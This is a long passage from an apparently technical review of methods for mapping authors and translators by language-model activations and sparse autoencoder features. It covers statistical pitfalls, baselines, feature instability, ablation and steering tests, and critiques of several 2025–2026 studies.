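With few texts and many features, a linear classifier can almost always separate two authors' texts perfectly. The classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted values. For ten texts and an SAE with 65,536 features, requiring an output of 1 for A's texts and −1 for B's gives ten equations with 65,536 unknowns. These have a solution unless one text's profile is a weighted sum of the others. The same holds for any other way of dividing the texts into two groups, such as by whether they were written on a Tuesday.

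Single features can also separate authors by luck. If authors A and B have five texts each, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten have the highest values. For a feature that has nothing to do with authorship and has no tied values, all 252 are equally likely, so the chance that all of A's texts rank above all of B's is 1/252. Among 65,536 such features, about 260 would rank A's texts above B's, and another 260 would rank B's above A's. A list of the ten most distinctive features could consist entirely of features that separate the authors by luck.

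Real features have many ties, since most are inactive in most texts. If a feature is active in each text with probability q, whoever wrote it, the chance that it is active in all five of A's texts and none of B's is

q⁵(1 − q)⁵

We would expect about 64 features in the dictionary to pass by chance for q = 0.5, but only 0.4 for q = 0.1. Features that respond to the same thing, such as passage length, also tend to pass by chance together, so a long list of features that all point the same way may be a single coincidence.

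With ten texts per author and no ties, the probability that a given feature passes by chance falls to 1 in 184,756, and the expected number of such features falls from 260 to 0.35. These figures assume that the texts are independent samples. Ten passages from one novel share characters, a setting and a narrator, so any difference they show may be between the two books rather than the two authors.

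One remedy is to choose the features using some works and test them on others. Of the 260 lucky features, only about one would also score higher on all five new texts by A than on any of five new texts by B. The analyst should hold out whole works, because a feature for a character's name will also activate on unseen chapters of the same novel. If the original separation was luck, a classifier will be right on about half of the held-out works.

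Another remedy is to shuffle the author labels, as Pronin and Kazartsev did with their word list. The analyst first measures the real separation, for example as the average distance between texts by different authors minus the average distance between texts by the same author. The next step is to assign the names at random, repeat everything that used the names, including the choice of features, and measure the separation again. After R shuffles,

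p = (1 + number of shuffles that separate at least as well) / (1 + R)

A p of 0.3 means that random names do this well almost a third of the time. Choosing the features using the real names and shuffling the names only afterwards makes p far too small.

The number of works limits how small p can be. With three novels by each of two authors, there are 20 ways to assign the names, and swapping A and B leaves the separation unchanged, so even a perfect result has a p of about 0.1. Cutting each novel into 50 passages doesn't help, because all passages from a novel must get the same name. If the authors cover subjects in different proportions, the analyst should also restrict shuffling to texts on the same subject.

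Principal component analysis doesn't use the authors' names, so it is less likely to separate the authors by luck. But ten texts can have nine components, and the expected number that separate the authors perfectly by luck is 9 × 2/252, or about 0.07. Trying several layers, pooling rules and scalings raises that number, so it is best to fix those choices before looking at the names.

Neither remedy rules out a difference that is real but irrelevant. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the punctuation feature that distinguished ChatGPT's texts from human ones scored 0.82 on held-out texts, where guessing gives 0.5. It worked on them because they came from the same dataset and ended in the same ways.

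### Simpler methods

Even if a separation holds up, a much simpler method might also have found it. The analyst should run each simpler method on the same texts, with the same held-out works and the same tuning effort.

| Method that separates the authors equally well | What follows |
|---|---|
| Counts of function words | The difference is visible in grammatical words, without a language model |
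| Bag of words | The difference is visible in vocabulary and may come from the subject |
| Dense embeddings | Separating the authors does not require labelled features |
| Averaged activations of the same reader model | The SAE adds labels but no separation |

For classification, SAE features often fail to beat such baselines. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether SAE classifiers add anything to five ordinary kinds of classifier. For each of 113 tasks, it selected the classifier with the best validation score, first from the ordinary five and then with SAE classifiers included. SAE classifiers were selected for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. SAEs also gave no overall benefit when there were few training examples, which is usual when comparing authors.

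Some SAE classifiers were also less reliable on unfamiliar texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the test texts were translated into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A map that includes texts in more than one language could have the same problem.

Sometimes an SAE has too few relevant features. In *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, an early blog post, SAE features were worse than raw activations at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A commenter who examined the code found that the SAE for one early layer had only two active features, the same two for every review. It helps to count how many features vary across the collection before drawing a map.

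Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a different kind of baseline, using SAEs whose training is restricted. In one version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values. In another, the encoder stays random. In a third, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On classification using a few features, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.

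The third version is far from random, because a cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which leaves room for considerable learning. Even so, convincing labels and decent separation are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. If a restricted SAE gives the same map, most of the separation comes from the reader model's activations rather than from the learned dictionary.

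In response to such results, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are for discovering concepts that nobody has specified. For example, people might click on a headline because of a familiar concept, such as surprise, that nobody had thought to test.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a case that partly supports this. A feature for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models then differed from 25 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On sentences with wrong labels, the feature did better than a classifier trained on raw activations. However, the team later found that this classifier also flagged mislabelled sentences.

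The reply is right that accuracy is the wrong measure for a map meant to discover differences, but it doesn't show that SAEs discover more than other methods. A fairer test would be to collect the main differences between two authors from SAE features, from word counts and from a language model that reads both sets of texts. A judge who doesn't know the authors could then check each difference on new works. SAEs would be worth using if they found differences that the judge confirmed and the other methods missed.

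### Splitting, absorption and low sensitivity

The next test is to redraw the map using another SAE trained on the same layer. The map may change because of feature splitting, for example, where a broad feature in a small SAE splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Suppose author A writes about potatoes and author B writes about soup. With the small SAE, their texts may both activate a general food feature, which places the authors close together. With the larger SAE, the texts may activate different features, and the authors may appear unrelated.

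Absorption is a related problem. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics feature that stays inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. SAE training encourages this because it rewards using fewer active features. An author who jokes mainly in puns could therefore have a low value for a general humour feature and appear humourless on a map of authors.

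Both problems can lower a feature's sensitivity, which is the probability that it activates on texts like those that normally activate it. To measure sensitivity, Tian and colleagues collected 15 examples that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated it. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new texts seem to have been fair tests, since human judges rated 79 percent of those that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples.

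Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Averages across all features would probably be lower, because the study excluded rare features and those that needed a long context. These exclusions removed 79 percent of the features in the largest SAEs.

Low sensitivity distorts a comparison less if it is the same for both authors. Suppose A and B are both ironic in 10 percent of their sentences. If the irony feature detects half of each author's irony, both profiles show 5 percent. But if it detects 90 percent of A's irony and only 40 percent of B's, which is drier, the profiles show 9 and 4 percent, and A looks more than twice as ironic. The analyst can check for this by having a judge mark the irony in both authors' texts and calculating the share that the feature detects for each author.

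Larger SAEs may not split features indefinitely. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. Its experiments used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different text collections shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions, while principal components fitted to the same collections shared at most 15 percent.

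Their theory also predicts that a broad feature lost in a medium-sized SAE should return in a large one. This happened with a feature for words beginning with "a", but the dip at medium size disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active features at once, so some splitting may result from forcing an SAE to use too few features. These SAEs represented whole texts instead of single tokens, so the results may not apply to the SAEs that most feature profiles use.

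The practical test of an author map is whether the same authors remain neighbours when the dictionary is four or eight times as large. If two authors stop being neighbours in the larger dictionary, their closeness came from the dictionary.

### Can a map be stable when its features are not?

Delisle and Tan found that retraining an SAE from a different random start also changes many of its features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if any of that SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, while about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent of them. More training reduced that 10 percent only to about 8 percent.

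The unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. Removing unstable features also did less harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even when four were removed for every stable one. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the explanations for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable features. Explanations for stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings.

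Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions differ. This evidence is suggestive, but the region's effective number of dimensions is about 60 percent of that of the whole space, so some overlap would be expected anyway.

A small example shows what this does to a map. Suppose the reader model represents long clauses and irony by two directions at right angles. Text A has both traits at strength 1, and text B has only long clauses. The first SAE has one feature for each trait. The second has a feature for long clauses and another halfway between the two directions, for ironic long clauses. The profiles are:

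| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Text B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Euclidean distance between profiles | 1 | 1.73 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distance after decoding | 1 | 1 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the texts perfectly, yet the second makes them look much less alike. Decoding removes the disagreement, because the decoder turns both pairs of profiles back into the same activations. The same is true of real mean-pooled profiles, apart from reconstruction error. For two SAEs on the same layer,

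W₁Δf₁ + Δē₁ = x̄_A − x̄_B = W₂Δf₂ + Δē₂

where Δf is the difference between the authors' profiles and Δē is the difference between their average errors. If the errors are small, decoded distances hardly depend on the SAE. Raw distances between profiles can, and Jaccard similarity can even more, since a feature that barely passes its threshold counts as much as a strong one.

So a map can be stable even when its features are not. A map of decoded profiles is nearly the same as a map of averaged activations, so the SAE mainly adds the feature labels, which are the part that can change. The analyst therefore needs to test the positions on the map separately from the labels given to the differences. To test the labels, the analyst can train a few SAEs from different starting values and report only the differences that recur in most of them. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from features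 that recurred across runs, and these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs.

Maps of style may be less stable than maps of subject, because unstable features often respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words, the sort of details that distinguish authors. Scaling every feature to equal variance worsens this instability by giving a rare, unstable feature as much influence as a common, stable one.

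Plausible labels aren't enough to show that a map is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic labels could still score well.

The set of active features can also change when a text's meaning barely does. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active on a noun such as "shovel" with and without adjectives in front of it. Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the noun's original features, even though the noun still named the same kind of object. Many of the lost features had only fallen to near zero, and in the middle layers about 60 percent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer.

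Bolik and colleagues also grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by the overlap of their active features. The groups matched human categories no better than groups based on ordinary activations, and overlap barely predicted which members of a category people consider typical. But on 30,000 passages of ordinary text, overlap often placed related passages near each other, such as those about political conferences.

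Pooling over a long passage should reduce the effect of single adjectives, because a feature that is missing on one noun may be active on the next. But it may not remove a consistent difference between authors. If one author uses an adjective with nearly every noun and another hardly uses any, their noun features could differ even when both authors describe the same objects. Mean pooling is safer here than a yes/no profile of a short text.

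### Comparing maps from different reader models

Features and activations don't correspond across layers or reader models, but the texts are the same, so the analyst can compare the distances between them. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard method for this, representational similarity analysis. It lists the distance between every pair of items in each space, then calculates the correlation between the two lists. A rank correlation is usually best, since two reader models may produce activations of very different sizes.

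For the four texts on gardening and law, the first reader gives the same distances as in the earlier example, where subject features have a value of 4 and author features a value of 2. In the second reader, subject features have a value of 2 and author features a value of 4.

| Pair of texts | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different author | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Same author, different subject | 5.66 | 2.83 |
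| Different subject and author | 6.32 | 6.32 |

The rank correlation is 0.5, although the readers agree only that texts with nothing in common are furthest apart, and disagree about whether subject or author matters more. With so few texts, 0.5 is also no better than luck, because half of all shuffles of the text names in the second reader's list give a correlation at least that high. With 200 texts, the same value would almost certainly be more than luck, but the readers could still disagree about authors. It is therefore useful to recalculate the correlation using only pairs on the same subject.

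Each shuffle has to permute the text labels rather than the individual distances, because every text appears in many pairs. If the real correlation is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence that the two maps agree beyond chance.

Lan and colleagues used the method on SAE features instead of texts. They first paired each feature in one model with the feature in another model that was active on the same tokens. In the middle layers of several models, the paired features were arranged similarly, much more so than random pairs. But they left out pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and line breaks, because these greatly reduced the similarity. Different reader models may therefore give more similar results for subjects than for punctuation habits, though nobody seems to have tested this on a map of authors.

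Agreement between several models is good evidence that the texts differ. It is weaker evidence about how any one model works, because different models can all detect the same differences in commas and contractions.

### Whether the model uses the difference

Information is decodable if a classifier can read it from a model's activations, but the model uses that information only if changing it would change the output. For example, a classifier might detect from the activations that a passage is from the nineteenth century even though this information doesn't affect the model's next word. Similarly, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that a feature's label describes the texts on which the feature is active, which is a correlation, and doesn't show what would happen without the feature.

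Ablation tests this by removing a feature while the model runs. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the new activation is

x′ = x − fᵢwᵢ

and the rest of the model continues from there. Liu and Deng did this with features that their analysis of the model's weights had linked to particular output words. For comparison, they removed another feature of similar strength that was active at the same position but had no such link. The linked feature changed the score of its word more in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for linked features and at most 0.13 for the others. They tested each feature on the text that activated it most strongly, so effects in ordinary text are probably smaller.

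To test whether the reader model uses the difference between authors A and B, one could measure how well it predicts held-out passages by A, then remove the features that distinguish A from B and measure again. Removing almost any active features makes predictions worse, so the increase in error has to be compared with the increase from removing equally strong features that don't distinguish the authors. If the two increases are 0.08 and 0.07, the distinction hardly matters to the model. If they are 0.08 and 0.01, the model does use the distinguishing features. Replacing the features' values in A's passages with their usual values in B's, as in Gwern's proposal, disrupts the model less than setting them to zero, because it keeps the activations closer to those of normal text.

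Even a clear effect wouldn't show that the model has a category for A. The features may stand for many separate habits, as in the earlier example of the two columnists, and removing them would make the model worse at predicting those habits. A stricter test would change only the features for one habit, such as semicolons, and check whether the model also gets worse at predicting A's other habits. If it does, something in the model connects these habits. That could still be a broader category, such as formal essayists, so the test would have to include other writers of that kind.

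Steering works in the opposite direction. Researchers raise a feature while the model writes and check whether the text changes as the label predicts. In *AxBench* (2025), a large evaluation by Wu and colleagues, a language model graded steered texts on fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. A text that failed any of the three scored zero overall. Further training and asking for the concept in the prompt both worked better than steering with SAE features.

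Some of that poor result came from choosing the wrong features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by comparing their activity with users' tags on posts from the question site Stack Exchange. They kept the features that seemed able to influence the output and chose a separate steering strength for each. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of further training that needs relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

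A steering experiment can fail because the label is wrong, the steering strength is unsuitable, or the feature helps the model recognise something without making it write that way. For example, a feature that activates on sarcasm in a reader's letter needn't make the model's reply sarcastic. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found that features in early layers were mostly tied to words in the input, while those in late layers were mostly tied to words the model was about to produce.

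Successful steering also has limits as evidence, because a feature may affect the output differently at its usual strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tried fixed values from 100 to 575 on every token, whereas a feature is normally inactive on most tokens. Strong steering can also make the writing worse in other ways, and several studies cited in *AxBench* report this trade-off.

Ablating one feature also affects others. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single features to zero in three small models and looked at the SAE for the next layer. In 74 to 89 percent of cases, at least one feature there switched on or off, often because it was already close to the cut-off. Li's new method for predicting these changes cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121 on the pair of SAEs tested, but it was worse at predicting how the model's choice between singular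 and plural verbs would change. Tracing an author feature through later SAEs therefore doesn't replace measuring the model's output.

Causal tests also can't show that an SAE has found the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on a benchmark that uses their features to change one fact in a model while leaving others alone. Partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72. A successful edit shows that the changed direction affects the output, but the SAE may still have divided up the activations arbitrarily.

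### When the SAE has no feature for a distinction

The model may still distinguish two authors who overlap on a map, because an SAE can miss much of what the activations contain. Korznikov and colleagues measured how much SAEs miss by testing them on artificial activations with known contents. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and mixed about 20 of them for each example, using some directions much more often than others. Four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 features, explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features for each token, recovered 43 percent.

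Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. The percentages may not apply to real activations, because those are more structured than these random mixtures. But the bias towards common features is a concern for maps of authors, because an SAE is likely to miss a pattern as rare as a minor novelist's style.

To check whether the SAE lost a difference between the two authors, the analyst can train a plain classifier on the reader model's activations. If the classifier can tell the authors apart in held-out works on matched subjects, the difference is in the activations and the SAE lost it. The analyst can then remove the classifier's direction from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at predicting either author's text. If the classifier fails too, the model may still represent the difference at another layer, or in a form that no single direction captures.

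## Comparing human authors and political speakers

No sizable published study seems to have placed human authors on one map by their pooled SAE features. Existing studies either compare authors by dense activations or use SAE features to study something else. *GPT and Prejudice* had suitable material for such a map, with 37 novels on many of the same subjects by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and three Brontë sisters. However, it matches SAE features to eleven themes, such as marriage, wealth and duty, rather than to novelists.

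### Thirteen books in dense activation space

The closest thing to an author map uses dense activations. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, cut novels into excerpts of roughly 10 to 100 tokens and ran them through Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They kept only the activations of each excerpt's last token and trained a linear classifier on them to distinguish George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. The classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time with long excerpts and deep layers. It did much worse with very short excerpts or in the earliest layers, where the last token's activations contain little information about the rest of the excerpt.

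The team then used 13 books by seven authors, with excerpts of 128 tokens and a small neural network as the classifier. It named the right book 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 8 percent. It confused books by the same author far more often than books by different authors:

| Author | Confusion between the author's own books | Confusion with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|
| Herman Melville | 6.6% | 2.1% |
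| Mark Twain | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Jane Austen | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Virginia Woolf | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Nathaniel Hawthorne | 45.6% | 3.3% |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the activations contain each author's style. The differences between the rows suggest that subject and date also matter. Hawthorne's two novels appeared in consecutive years, and both are set in New England towns with a Puritan past. Woolf's two novels are her first. Melville's *Moby-Dick* and *Pierre* also appeared a year apart, but one is about whaling and the other about a family's secrets, and the classifier rarely confused them.

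When the team shuffled the tokens of each excerpt, a linear classifier still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97 percent accuracy. Vocabulary alone, which includes the characters' names, is therefore enough to tell these two novels apart.

The other test used three French novels and their English translations. A classifier trained to separate Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French was right 79 percent of the time on the French texts and 82 percent on the English ones. On pairs that included Zola's *Germinal*, accuracy was only 63 to 65 percent. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the geometry of the activations carries over between languages. But a translation replaces nearly all the words and keeps the characters, events and setting, so the classifier probably separated the two novels largely by their subject matter, a provincial marriage in one and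 a civil war in the other.

The team also tried to rule out topic as the explanation by separating novels that two AI models had written on the same six topics. This test shows that differences in topic are not always needed to tell authors apart. It does not show how much topic contributes for the human novelists, whose training and test excerpts came from the same books.

The study maps the books in two ways. The first map applies UMAP to the inner activations of the 13-book classifier. That network had learned to separate the books, so the gaps between them mean little, but the remaining overlap between Austen's three novels is informative. The second map uses no classifier. It averages the activations for each book and applies multidimensional scaling to the cosine distances. On the second map, Woolf and Joyce are apart from the others, Austen's novels form their own group, and the three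 American authors are in the middle. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between modernist and traditional narration. It could equally be a contrast in date, because Austen's books appeared between 1811 and 1815, the Americans' between 1850 and 1883, and Woolf's and Joyce's between 1915 and 1922.

The linear classifier for Eliot and Woolf reached its best accuracy with only the largest 16 or so principal components. This is encouraging for maps in general, because the difference between the two novels lies along directions in which the excerpts vary a lot, and principal component analysis would not discard it.

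### Unseen novels, genre and memory

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, tested whether models recognise an author in a book they were not trained on. This study also used dense representations, with no SAE. The authorship data were three novels by each of 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937. The models were trained on single sentences of 20 to 50 words from two of each author's novels, and the test included sentences from the third.

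The two best models, Llama 3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 XL, identified the right author for more than half of all test sentences. On the unseen novels, they were right about 6.5 times as often as random guessing, which would be right one time in 27. Every method did better on novels that had supplied some of its training sentences. So some, but not all, of what looks like an author's style is specific to one book.

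For genre, the study used 30 novels, each by a different author, divided into fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. A model therefore can't identify the genre by recognising an author's style from another novel. On unseen novels, the two best models were still right about 2.5 times as often as guessing would be. However, the test had only one unseen novel per genre, and the novels date from 1726 to 2003, so some of the differences may reflect period rather than genre.

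Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences to find out what the models relied on. Removing punctuation and capital letters slightly lowered accuracy for authors but hardly changed it for genre, which makes sense because punctuation habits vary more by writer than by genre. Masking all function words lowered accuracy considerably in both tasks, but masking the same number of random words lowered it more. The models therefore did not depend especially on the common words that stylometry has traditionally counted.

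Shuffling the words also reduced Flan-T5 XL's accuracy below that of a simple classifier that ignores word order. This is compatible with the result of the shuffling test on Eliot and Woolf because the two tests measure different things. Sarfati and colleagues appear to have trained new classifiers on the shuffled excerpts, so their result shows that vocabulary is enough to separate two novels. Hicke and Mimno gave shuffled sentences to models trained on normal ones, and the drop in accuracy shows that those models relied on word order.

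They also measured how each author uses words in context, by averaging Flan-T5 XL's vectors for every word. The more an author's usage differed from the average, the more often the fine-tuned model recognised that author, with a correlation of 0.57. There was no such relation for genres. The result for authors gives some support for using SAE features, which also depend on context.

A model may also recognise a famous book instead of its style. When Hicke and Mimno asked Llama 3 8B who had written each passage, without further training, it named the right author 33 percent of the time. It was right 88 percent of the time for Dickens and 1.3 percent for Marie Corelli, a once popular novelist. Its accuracy for each author correlated at 0.65 with the length of that author's Wikipedia page. After training on the task, its accuracy fell to 44 percent for Dickens and rose to 62 percent for Corelli.

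Flan-T5 XL named the right author for only one passage in the authorship test, but after training it did almost as well as Llama. Before any training, it also picked the right genre from a list of five for 44 percent of passages, so a model can distinguish genres without being able to identify who wrote the books.

Memorisation is a serious problem for a feature map of famous authors. If the reader model recognises a passage from *Great Expectations*, features for Dickens or Victorian London may activate even if the passage's style is not distinctive. The map would then partly reflect which authors are grouped together in encyclopedias the model has learned from. Sarfati and colleagues tested for memorisation by having their models continue passages from the novels, and found that the models did not reproduce substantial parts. But a model may be able to identify who wrote a passage even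 if it can't reproduce the text that follows. A better check is to ask the reader model who wrote each passage and redraw the map without the passages it identifies. It is safer still to use texts that are unpublished or newer than the model.

### Two translators of the same novel

*Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2025) uses novels in seven languages, each with two professional English translations. It uses SAE features but takes them from a single token instead of pooling them over a text.

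Translations of the same source are among the best available controls for topic. Both translators had to describe the same events in the same order, so the characters, places and plot cannot be used to identify who translated a paragraph. The translations differ in word choice and sentence construction. In one Italian example, the sea "plays funny tricks" in one version and "makes extraordinary changes" in the other. Comparisons of Bible translations with fully shared content rely on the same principle.

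The control is incomplete, however. Two translations may be decades apart, follow different spelling rules or come from publishers with different conventions for dialogue. One novel per translator is also too few to separate the translator's general habits from choices made for that book.

Scalena and colleagues first trained text classifiers to tell the two human translations and a machine translation apart. Accuracy averaged 86 percent and ranged from 77 percent for Japanese sources to 99 percent for Chinese ones. Two people sorted 100 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* into human and machine translation and were right only about 60 percent of the time.

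The team then looked for the layers of Google's Gemma 2 that contain this difference. They prompted the model with 20 sample translations, either all human or all machine-made, and trained a linear classifier on the last token's activations to predict whether the text classifier would judge the model's next translation human or machine-made. The middle layers worked best, with about 95 percent accuracy in the 2-billion-parameter model. The best layer was 13 in that model and 21 in the 9-billion-parameter model. This fits the earlier evidence that middle layers work slightly better for classification. But the test compares people with machines, so the best layer for telling two people apart could be different.

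To make the model imitate one translator, the team compared SAE features from two sets of 20 prompts. One set contained samples by the target translator, and the other contained machine translations or samples by the second translator. They kept the 40 features whose values best distinguished the two sets. While the model translated a new paragraph, they raised the features typical of the target translator to their usual level and lowered those typical of the other set.

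The table gives the probability that the text classifier assigned to the target translator. The trained adjustment, ReFT, uses the same 20 samples to learn a change to the activations.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No samples | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 samples in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Steering with averaged activations | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
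| Trained adjustment | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| SAE features, contrast with machine translation | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| SAE features, contrast with the other translator | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The SAE features did better than the other methods on both Gemma models, though only by a small margin on the larger one. On Llama, they did worse than two simpler methods. Only one SAE was available for Llama, at layer 19, which may not be the best layer. An automatic measure of translation quality stayed about the same.

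These probabilities are all well below one half, and some of the gain comes from sounding human in general. If steering only made the text sound more human, the target would receive half of the total probability for the two human translators. With machine translation as the contrast, that total was 0.46 for Gemma 2 9B, and the target received 0.33. For Llama, the total was 0.59 and the target received 0.31, so the steered text resembled the other translator almost as much as the target.

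Scalena and colleagues show that SAE features can capture a difference between two people when the subject is held constant. They do not show what that difference consists of, and they leave interpreting the selected features to future work.

### Five literary axes

*LITERARYBIGFIVE* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses dense activations from Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat to place authors along five axes fixed in advance. The axes are classicism (formal, balanced prose), ornateness, narrativity (telling events in order), emotionality and analyticity (reasoning in abstract terms). Each axis has a few anchor books, such as *Robinson Crusoe* and *The Call of the Wild* for narrativity.

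GPT-4 rewrote 1,322 passages from the anchor books in a neutral style with the same meaning. For an original passage x⁺ and its neutral version x⁻, the difference in activations is

δ = a(x⁻, x⁺) − a(x⁻, x⁻)

where a is the activation of the last token after the model has processed the two passages in that order. The average of δ over all passages from an axis's anchor books gives the raw axis.

The five raw axes turned out to be nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.87. Zhang and colleagues therefore find the direction u that the five have most in common and subtract it from each raw axis v:

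v′ = v − (u · v)u

They call u the direction of overall expressiveness. To locate an author, they take about ten passages, measure the last token's activation along each refined axis, and average the results over the passages and three layers. They convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means no tendency in either direction.

After the subtraction, the average size of the cosines between axes fell to 0.27, which Zhang and colleagues offer as evidence that the axes are now distinct. Much of this drop is automatic, because removing what five similar vectors have in common leaves five vectors that roughly cancel when added together. If they are equally long, their average cosine has to be −0.25, so 0.27 is about as low as the average size could go. The five refined axes also span only four dimensions, so at any one layer a text's score on one axis follows from its scores on the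 other four.

The shared direction probably includes a difference between human writing and GPT-4's. In every pair, a person wrote the original and GPT-4 wrote the neutral version, so any habit of GPT-4's affects all five raw axes in the same way. Modern vocabulary would do the same, since GPT-4 probably replaced old-fashioned words throughout. Some of u may also distinguish new text from repeated text, because the formula's neutral case has the model process the same passage twice, and it can predict the second copy almost perfectly.

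Comparing plain human prose with florid GPT-4 prose would help separate these explanations. If u represents expressiveness, a florid GPT-4 story should score higher on it than a human-written instruction manual. If u represents human authorship, the manual should score higher. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. Removing u makes sense for a map of human authors under any of these explanations, but it removes only what the five axes share. GPT-4 may have had to change an eighteenth-century essay more than a Jack London story, and that extra change would remain in the classicism axis.

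The published coordinates suggest a further problem, which becomes visible when the ten works are in order of date:

| Work | Year | Classicism | Emotionality | Analyticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon, *Essays* | 1625 | 68.3 | 9.5 | 33.6 |
| Burke, *Reflections on the Revolution in France* | 1790 | 75.7 | 12.1 | 25.7 |
| Austen, *Pride and Prejudice* | 1813 | 66.6 | 30.3 | 38.9 |
| Newman, *Apologia Pro Vita Sua* | 1864 | 51.9 | 27.0 | 38.0 |
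| Stevenson, *Kidnapped* | 1886 | 39.0 | 44.7 | 38.9 |
| Faulkner, *The Sound and the Fury* | 1929 | 23.9 | 81.4 | 53.8 |
| Christie, *Murder on the Orient Express* | 1934 | 31.3 | 57.4 | 61.5 |
| Orwell, *1984* | 1949 | 30.3 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Hemingway, *The Old Man and the Sea* | 1952 | 24.0 | 81.1 | 65.1 |
| Ishiguro, *Never Let Me Go* | 2005 | 24.3 | 80.2 | 66.7 |

Each of the three axes completely separates the works written before 1900 from the later ones. Classicism and emotionality have a correlation of −0.96 across the ten works, so they are practically one axis. The choice of anchor books is a likely explanation. The classicism anchors are eighteenth-century essays, while the anchors for emotionality (novels by Woolf and D. H. Lawrence) and analyticity (works by T. S. Eliot and Bertrand Russell) are all from the early twentieth century. An axis built from Eliot and Russell may measure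 modern prose as much as reasoning. That would explain why the novella *The Old Man and the Sea* scores almost twice as high for analyticity as Bacon's *Essays*.

Zhang and colleagues report that the coordinates agree with literary consensus, with an average correlation of 0.96. For this consensus, they used ratings of four books by three language models, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 3. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Correlations calculated from the published ratings are above 0.99 for classicism and emotionality but only about 0.80 for narrativity. The raters also knew the names of the axes and presumably the books' reputations, so their agreement with each other is not independent evidence. Ratings by literary scholars who see unfamiliar passages without titles would be a stronger test.

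### Party in 190,491 congressional tweets

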